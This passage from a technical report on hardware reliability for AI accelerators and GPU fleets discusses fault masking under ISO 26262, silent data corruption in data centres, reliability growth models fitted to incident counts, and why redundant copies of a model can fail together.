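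The best choice of blocks depended on the size of the accelerator and the manufacturing process. It can also depend on the network, because the unit that moves data in and out of memory was more vulnerable than the activation unit for one image classifier but not for another. A design that meets the target for one network therefore may not meet it for another.

### Does masking count as protection?

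In the improved accelerator above, the designers count 95% of arithmetic faults as harmless because the network masks them. Without this assumption, the arithmetic check leaves 10 FIT instead of 0.5. The residual rate rises from 4.7 to 14.2 FIT, and the single-point fault metric falls to 97.3%. To bring the metric back to 99%, the check would have to catch 99% of arithmetic faults instead of 90%.

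ISO 26262 allows engineers to count faults that cannot lead to a dangerous failure as safe. Faults in a circuit whose output is never used clearly qualify. There is also a good argument for including faults that the network masks, because the calculation is supposed to estimate dangerous failures, and most wrong activations do not cause one. He and colleagues criticize methods that treat every error in a hardware block as a failure, since these overestimate the failure rate. Designers who relied on such methods might use chip area to protect against errors that would never affect the car.

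However, masking by a network is a measured average that depends on the measurement conditions. He and colleagues accepted an output of Yolo as correct if its quality score was within 10% of normal, or 20% in a second analysis. For a translation network, the choice of tolerance alone greatly changed the failure rates of some parts of the chip. Networks in FP16 also usually had higher failure rates than the same networks with 8-bit or 16-bit integers. In a car, neither a quality score nor a classifier's top answer is quite the right measure, because mistaking a lorry for open sky is dangerous but mistaking it for a bus may be harmless.

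Retraining a network can change the fraction of faults it masks, even if the hardware stays the same. If a new version masks 85% of arithmetic faults instead of 95%, the improved accelerator's residual rate rises from 4.7 to 5.7 FIT. Its single-point fault metric falls to 98.9%, so the chip no longer meets the ASIL D target.

The masking argument is also much weaker for permanent faults. A transient error has one chance to cause a wrong answer, but a permanent defect may affect every image. If each image has an independent 95% chance of masking the error, the chance that 100 images in a row mask it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. At 30 images per second, the defect would almost certainly cause a wrong answer within four seconds. In reality, the outcomes are not independent. Some defects never matter for a given network, but engineers can't identify them from an average masking rate.

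A 2025 experiment by Nabil and colleagues shows how easily poor testing can be mistaken for masking. They injected faults into an emulated NVDLA running an image classifier and compared its outputs with those of a fault-free run. Single faults in important signals reduced accuracy by about 10%, and 32 simultaneous faults reduced it by 95%. They describe the first result both as moderate resilience and as a detection rate of 10%. If comparing outputs is the safeguard, a 10% detection rate means that it misses most single faults. Some of the missed faults may be harmless on all inputs, but others may cause wrong outputs on different images.

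Likhopoy and colleagues faced a similar problem with unused functions. They warn that software engineers generally won't promise that a function will stay inactive, because a later version of the software may use it. Yet they counted faults in functions outside the planned software as safe.

A cautious analysis would count masking only for transient faults, use the least favourable network and outcome measure that the product allows, and repeat the measurement after every retraining. Designers can also make masking more dependable with range limits, which would turn many large errors into small ones. In He and colleagues' tests, an error of at most 100 in a single layer output led to a wrong answer in fewer than 4% of cases, but a larger error did so in more than 45%. Engineers can test range limits as a safeguard instead of relying on the network's natural tolerance.

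### What the AI safety standards add

ISO 26262 was written for systems that behave correctly unless something breaks, but a neural network can misread a road sign even when the hardware works perfectly. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, therefore covers three causes of dangerous behaviour: a network that isn't good enough for its task, mistakes in development, and random hardware errors. It extends the safety process to cover training data, network testing and monitoring after release. Developers can use this extended process to record which masking figure they relied on and to require a new measurement when the weights change.

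ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the same year, gives guidance for all industries but sets no requirements. It sorts AI systems by their role in a safety function and by how well existing safety methods fit the technology. It also describes how a conventional system can supervise an AI system, for example by stopping a robot that comes too close to a person. Such a supervisor can limit the harm from a wrong output whether a bad weight or a flipped bit caused it.

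Neither document replaces the ISO 26262 hardware metrics or says how much masking engineers may count.

### What is missing for language models in data centres

Data-centre operators could use the same arithmetic, but they lack most of the inputs. Chip makers don't publish raw failure rates for the memory, arithmetic and control logic of their GPUs. The rate of 514 FIT that Lei and colleagues measured at ByteDance can't replace these raw rates, because it counts corruption that had already passed the factory's tests, ByteDance's screening and ECC. If the eight machines they examined in detail were typical, about 450 FIT would come from computation and 64 FIT from memory, but eight machines are too few for a reliable breakdown.

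Operators also don't know what share of these faults is harmless. *DLAFI* describes a tool that imitates permanent faults in the arithmetic arrays of accelerators and is fast enough for language models. Researchers could use it to start measuring that share, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a failure. In their Ethos-U55 study, Tyagi and colleagues call the definition of silent corruption for language models an open question.

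Severity is just as unclear, because a general-purpose model has no fixed use. No published standard appears to set a maximum rate of silent corruption for language models in training or in service.

An operator could set its own target. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 GPUs and accepts an average of one undetected incident per run. The run takes 21.6 million GPU-hours, so the limit is

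1 / 21,600,000 × 10⁹ ≈ 46 FIT per GPU.

If the failure rate is 514 FIT, safeguards would have to catch about 91% of incidents. The true requirement is probably higher, because 514 FIT includes only the incidents that ByteDance's detector found. SDCHunter detected 91% of injected errors, but nobody has measured what share of natural faults it would catch.

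## Can software reliability models describe hardware faults in AI systems?

A FIT rate is an average, and forecasting with it assumes that the hardware will keep failing equally often. At ByteDance, silent corruption seemed to become rarer as operators removed the faulty GPUs that AEGIS found. Software engineers have modelled this kind of decline since the early 1970s. Their reliability growth models use the dates of past failures to estimate how many faults remain and how often those faults will cause failures. Like a program under test, a GPU fleet starts with an unknown number of defects, and each failure reveals one of them.

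### What a reliability growth model assumes

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the idea behind software reliability models. A program starts with a finite number of faults. Developers run it until it fails, correct the fault that caused the failure, and run it again. Each correction leaves fewer faults, so failures tend to become rarer. To predict how the program will behave in service, they must also test it with inputs that are statistically representative of that use.

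A software reliability model for GPUs treats the whole fleet as the program and each defective GPU as one fault. The fault counts as corrected when operators take the GPU out of service.

The Goel-Okumoto model is one of the simplest growth models. The National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015) lists it among the classic ones. The expected number of failures by time t is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

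Here a is the number of failures that would occur if testing went on forever, and b is the rate at which each remaining fault causes a failure. The failure rate at time t is the slope of this curve, which equals b × (a − m(t)), or b times the expected number of remaining faults. Suppose a is 20 and b is 0.1 per month. The expected failure rate is then two a month at first. After ten months, developers can expect to have found 12.6 faults, and the remaining 7.4 cause about 0.74 failures a month.

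The actual failures scatter randomly around this curve. Statisticians call this a non-homogeneous Poisson process, which is a Poisson process whose rate changes over time.

For simplicity, the formula also gives every fault the same b, which makes all faults equally easy to find. It assumes that each fault causes only one failure, because developers remove the fault completely as soon as it appears.

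### The AEGIS incidents as a growth curve

Lei and colleagues report 13 incidents in the first half of the AEGIS deployment and five in the second. The calculation below is only illustrative and assumes that each half contained 17.5 million of the 35 million GPU-hours, which the report on AEGIS does not state.

Let x be the share of faults that remain undiscovered after 17.5 million GPU-hours. The two counts then give

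a(1 − x) = 13

a(1 − x²) = 18.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives 1 + x = 18/13, so x is about 0.385 and a is 13 / (1 − 0.385), or about 21.1. Since x equals e^(−17.5b), b is about 0.055 per million GPU-hours.

According to this fit, about 3.1 incidents remain. The current rate is 0.055 × 3.1, or about 0.171 incidents per million GPU-hours (171 FIT), which is a third of the 514 FIT average. The initial rate would have been about 1,150 FIT.

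In the earlier example of a 90-day run with a limit of 46 FIT, the difference would mean that an operator's safeguards have to catch only 73% of incidents instead of 91%.

However, two counts are just enough to determine two unknowns, so the curve passes through the data exactly whether or not the model is right. The estimates also change a great deal if a single incident moves from one half to the other:

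| Incidents in first and second half | Estimated total, a | Remaining | Current rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 115 FIT |
| 13 and 5 (observed) | 21.1 | 3.1 | 171 FIT |
| 12 and 6 | 24.0 | 6.0 | 238 FIT |
| 11 and 7 | 30.3 | 12.3 | 316 FIT |
| 9 and 9 | No limit | No limit | 514 FIT |

### Did the rate really fall?

If the rate had been constant, each of the 18 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either half, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 5 would occur about 10% of the time. The decline is plausible, but chance could easily have produced it.

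The evidence is weaker still because the 18 incidents were not independent. Only 13 GPUs caused them, so some incidents were repeat failures of the same GPU. Counting only each GPU's first failure would be better, but Lei and colleagues don't report when those occurred. If the 13 first failures had split nine to four, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 27% of the time.

The two halves may also have contained different numbers of GPU-hours. If the first half contained 60% of them and the incident rate was constant, there would be a 21% chance of 13 or more incidents in that half. Checking a smaller sample of operations in the second half would also have lowered its count.

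Even if the rate did fall, the assumption of a finite number of faults would be hard to defend. Unlike software, GPUs wear out, and many of the defects at ByteDance first appeared after about a year of service. New defects therefore arise while operators are removing old ones. Replacement GPUs may also be defective.

Attempts to remove a fault can also fail. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most growth models assume corrections are perfect, or average out the effects of bad ones. They consider it fairly easy to allow for a correction that does nothing, but much harder to allow for one that introduces a new fault. The reboot that only seemed to fix a GPU at ByteDance was a correction that did nothing.

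The assumption that all faults are equally easy to find may be the most misleading. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures of a command and control system during testing. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to first reveal the faults that cause frequent failures, so later faults take longer to find and correcting them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

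Defective GPUs vary at least as much in how often they fail. Suppose a fleet starts with 20 defective GPUs that are each found at a rate of 0.1 per million GPU-hours of fleet operation, and 100 that are each found at a rate of 0.001. After 35 million GPU-hours, operators will have found about 23 of them, 18 in the first half and five in the second. Fitting the Goel-Okumoto model to the exact expected numbers gives an estimate of 1.5 remaining defects, when 97 remain. In the next 100 million GPU-hours, the fleet would have about ten more incidents, compared with the 1.5 predicted by the model.

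### Curves that do not level off

Another common growth model, the power-law process, has no finite stock of faults. NIST's *NHPP power law*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, gives the expected number of failures as a constant times a power of time. To avoid using a and b again, the formula can be written as

M(t) = c × t^k,

with a failure rate of c × k × t^(k − 1). If k is below 1, the rate falls, but ever more slowly and never to zero. If k is above 1, the rate rises, so the same formula can describe a fleet that is wearing out.

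For the AEGIS counts, k is about 0.47, so each doubling of total GPU-hours multiplies total incidents by 18/13, or about 1.38. The growth slope, 1 − k, is about 0.53, which is within the range of 0.3 to 0.6 that NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* gives as typical for industrial tests. This agreement proves little, since many series of 18 events with a declining rate would have a slope in this range.

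The power law has often described improvements in hardware. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth Models* (2015), such models apply when engineers improve a system by repeatedly testing it, analysing its failures and fixing them. ByteDance removed individual GPUs but left the design unchanged, so the next delivery could contain as many defects as the last.

A model with a constant inflow of new defects describes this situation more directly. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, discuss a similar proposal by Bastani and Chen from 1990, which adds two independent Poisson processes. The failure rate falls over time in one and stays fixed in the other. Bastani and Chen wanted to allow for errors in AI programs that nobody can remove, but the sum also suits a fleet in which old defects disappear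 and new ones keep arriving:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)) + rt.

If r new defects appear per million GPU-hours, the incident rate eventually settles at r. Operators then find defects as fast as new ones arise, and about r/b defective GPUs are undiscovered at any time.

Two counts can't determine the three unknowns, so r has to come from somewhere else. If r is 0.1 per million GPU-hours, or 100 FIT, the rest of the formula can again match the AEGIS data exactly. The table compares the forecasts for another 35 million GPU-hours:

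| Model | Current rate | Expected further incidents | Long-term rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 514 FIT | 18 | 514 FIT |
| Goel-Okumoto | 171 FIT | 2.7 | Zero |
| Power law | 241 FIT | 6.9 | Falls ever more slowly |
| Inflow of 100 FIT | 194 FIT | 4.7 | 100 FIT |

The last three models match both observed counts exactly, but their forecasts differ by up to a factor of 2.6. The inflow model is the most realistic of the four for a fleet that ages and receives new GPUs. An operator could estimate r by recording the age of each GPU at its first confirmed error and the number of GPUs in service at each age.

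The National Research Council doubts that growth models can predict even software reliability well. It says they have "at best, limited use" for a program still in development, partly because corrections sometimes introduce new defects. It also criticizes the models for depending on time, since the same program can be more reliable for one group of users than for another.

### Why the workload matters

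An operational profile is the mix of inputs and tasks that a system meets in use, with the probability of each. The failure rate is an average over this mix. If a program fails once in 1,000 uses of one function and never in any other, a user who spends half the time on that function will consider the program unreliable, while another user may never see a failure. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody knew how to use test results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

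The errors of ByteDance's defective GPUs depended partly on the input values and the number format. Engineers normally think of this kind of dependence as a software problem, because they describe hardware failures in terms of age, heat and load.

Suppose a defect corrupts one in a million multiplications when an input is larger than 10, and none otherwise. If 0.1% of the inputs in a training job are that large, one multiplication in a billion is wrong. If the next job uses a different normalization and 5% of its inputs are that large, one multiplication in 20 million is wrong. The error rate is 50 times as high, although the chip has not changed.

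The profile can also shift within a single job, because activations and gradients change as the model learns. GPU-hours are only a rough measure of exposure, because a GPU waiting for data ages but can't corrupt a matrix product. Hong and colleagues suggest tracking an AI system's usage, such as the number of calls to an algorithm or the miles a car has driven, instead of calendar time. For GPUs, operators could count operations of each type and format.

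*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) gives two examples of a changed profile exposing a software fault. The Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. One of its software faults occurred only when an operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast. The first Ariane 5 rocket reused navigation software from Ariane 4. None of Ariane 4's three losses in 116 launches came from this software, but Ariane 5's greater horizontal acceleration caused a number to overflow, and both navigation computers crashed.

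A GPU that has run one model for a year without errors may still fail on another. Lei and colleagues warn that even tests built to match the structure of the planned training job can't cover all its input values. Replaying recorded steps from the actual job comes closer to the real workload, but only for the part of training that has already happened. A growth curve fitted to AEGIS data describes only one company's jobs during one period, so another operator with the same GPUs might find more or fewer defects.

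### Models designed for AI systems

Hong and colleagues propose a framework that separates how often something disturbs an AI system from how well the system copes. Disturbances include unfamiliar inputs, noisy data and deliberate attacks. If disturbances of type j arrive at a rate λⱼ, and each one causes a failure with probability pⱼ, the total failure rate is

λ = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λₖpₖ.

The arrival rates can change with the environment. The probabilities depend on the system's own properties, such as its ability to recognize unfamiliar inputs. Hong and colleagues calculate each probability from a weighted score s of these properties:

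p = e^s / (1 + e^s).

The paper applies its framework mainly to software because it considers traditional methods adequate for hardware failures. But it also mentions the effect of hardware errors on software as a new challenge, and the formula suits this case well. Suppose wrong activations disturb a service 100 times a year and s is −3. Each disturbance then has a 4.7% chance of causing a failure, so the service would have about 4.7 failures a year. If range limits on the activations lower s to −4.5, the probability falls to 1.1%, or about one failure a year.

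The calculation is close to the one in an FMEDA. Detectors such as AEGIS can supply the arrival rates, and fault injection can supply the probabilities. However, the workload affects both factors, so they are not fully separate. In training, the probability also depends on earlier errors, which may already have changed the weights.

Hong and colleagues leave modelling the arrival process to future research. They use ordinary growth models to analyse data from self-driving cars tested in California between December 2017 and November 2019. An event is a disengagement, in which the computer or the human driver decides that the human must take over. Disengagements per thousand miles fell over the two years for Waymo, Cruise and PonyAI but stayed about the same for Zoox. Better software could explain the decline, but so could easier routes, because the models adjust for distance but not for the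 difficulty of driving.

Another weakness of standard models is that they treat errors in different parts of a system as independent. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*. They study the perception system of a self-driving car, which works in stages. Cameras and laser scanners collect data, separate programs detect objects in the images and in the scans, and another program combines the results to locate each object. A primary error originates in the stage where it appears, for example when the detector misses a car in a clear image. A propagated error results from bad input, for example when the detector misses the car because the image was noisy.

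The records don't show which kind an error is, and a bad image does not always lead to a detection error. Pan, Zhang and colleagues therefore use a point process, a model of events scattered over time, and divide the error rate of each stage into two parts:

error rate = rate of primary errors + rate of errors caused by earlier stages.

Suppose a detector makes two primary errors an hour, and each bad image from the camera causes 0.3 further errors on average. If the camera produces ten bad images an hour, the detector makes five errors an hour, three of them propagated. Replacing the detector could remove at most two of the five, so the engineers should start with the camera.

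The statistical method reverses this calculation. It starts with guesses for both parts of the rate and uses them to estimate how likely each error is to be primary. It then improves the guesses and repeats the two steps until the guesses settle. For data, the researchers ran a driving simulator and injected errors at chosen times by adding noise to camera images or deleting points from laser scans. These errors imitate bad sensor data, not defective chips. The researchers report accurate predictions and less computation than the conventional method needs.

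The distinction between primary and propagated errors would still be useful in a GPU cluster. Counting the corrupted scatter at ByteDance and the crash it caused as separate faults would double the estimated fault rate. But a single wrong activation can corrupt thousands of numbers within one training step, so an analyst would need to model events such as "this GPU returned a wrong tensor" and "the loss spiked" rather than individual wrong numbers.

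### What failure-free operation can prove

An operator can run the system for a long time and see whether it fails, instead of extrapolating from past failures. If failures occur at a constant rate L, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−LT), which is 5% when LT is about 3. After 3/L hours without a failure, the operator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below L. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the same rule, along with a requirement of 4.6/L hours for 99% confidence. If one failure occurs during the test, 95% confidence requires about 4.7/L hours.

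Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion in another way. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the program, the chance that it will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An observer would have to see a billion hours without failure to have the same confidence in a billion more.

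For the most critical systems, such tests would take too long. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives the example of a flight computer whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of more than a million years before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Growth models do not shorten the tests enough. Extending the trend from one program's first six bugs, the paper estimates that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

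GPU operators have less extreme targets and many identical devices. To show that the rate is below 46 FIT, they need

3 / (46 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 65 million GPU-hours

without a failure, which 10,000 GPUs accumulate in about nine months. A limit of 10 FIT would take the same fleet almost three and a half years, but 100,000 GPUs would need only about four months.

The most important of Ladkin's conditions for such claims is that someone detects and records every failure, and silent corruption violates it. If a detector catches only 20% of incidents, a fleet needs five times as many GPU-hours without an alarm to support the same claim, and the operator has to know the detection rate. A year without alarms on a fleet with no detector provides almost no evidence about silent corruption.

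Total device-hours also don't show how old the devices are. A test of 10,000 new GPUs accumulates 7.2 million GPU-hours in 30 days, but it can't reveal defects that develop after a year. Schäbe and Braband note that the constant-rate model excludes ageing, so the operator would have to test GPUs of different ages separately.

AI models change more often than the hardware they run on. Schäbe and Braband write that after a bug fix, a component usually counts as a different one, and its earlier record no longer applies. If a company replaces its deployed model every three months, 10,000 GPUs give each version about 22 million GPU-hours. Even with no failures, that is only enough to show a failure rate below about 137 FIT, and the target is 46 FIT. Hours from earlier versions still provide evidence about the GPUs if the new model uses the GPUs in a similar way, but not about how many errors the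 new model masks.

### Copies that fail together

Redundancy offers a way around these long tests. Suppose three copies of a system vote on every result, and each copy is wrong once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong in the same run is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹².

Butler and Finelli calculate a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run per second, assuming that the copies fail independently. Under that assumption, engineers could show very high reliability by testing each copy separately, which takes far less time than testing the whole system. But if the copies do not fail independently, the failure probability could be as high as 1% per hour.

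Independence is a reasonable assumption for some hardware faults. Butler and Finelli accept it for physical faults when the copies have separate housings and power supplies, are electrically isolated and are well shielded from their surroundings. GPUs in a data centre rarely meet all these conditions. Min, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, summarize an analysis of GPU failures on the Titan supercomputer. Both the location of a cabinet and a GPU's position inside it influenced when the GPU failed. The times of memory errors and of lost connections to the main processor were also highly correlated. The system detected these failures, so silent corruption may follow a different pattern. Still, an operator who compares two GPUs would do well to choose them from different cabinets.

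Design faults are a much more serious problem for redundancy. In the best-known experiment, which Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of the inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence.

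Littlewood and Strigini give two reasons why separately developed versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs. Different teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others for every team. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails independently on 7% of these and on no others. Each version then fails on 0.07% of all inputs. Two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.07², or about 0.005%, of all inputs, which is 100 times the rate if their failures were independent across all inputs. Separate versions still help, but much less than multiplying their overall failure rates would suggest.

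Copies of a language model are more alike than Knight and Leveson's programs, since they normally have the same weights and code. Comparing their outputs works well for detecting a defect in one GPU, because a healthy GPU is unlikely to make the same error. It does not work if both copies loaded the same damaged checkpoint or are affected by the same compiler bug, because both then give the same wrong answer.

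When servers vote on each answer, even a rare shared fault can cause more errors than all the independent faults. If three servers each give a wrong answer once in a million requests, voting reduces the error rate to about 3 × 10⁻¹². If a damaged checkpoint also makes all three servers wrong together once in a hundred million requests, these shared errors are more than 3,000 times as common as the independent errors that remain after voting. Adding a fourth or fifth server with the same checkpoint would not reduce the shared errors. Operators would gain more by checking the weights against a copy that they verified before deployment.

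Testing may not reveal in time that versions' failures are not independent. Butler and Finelli imagine software versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they actually fail together once in 10⁷ hours, engineers could test for 100 years and probably still see no joint failure.

An operator could reduce shared faults by running the second copy on a different type of chip with a different compiler. The two copies would then round differently even without a fault, so the operator could no longer compare them bit by bit and would miss small errors. Different chips are worse than identical GPUs for finding a defective device, but better for finding a bug that identical GPUs share.
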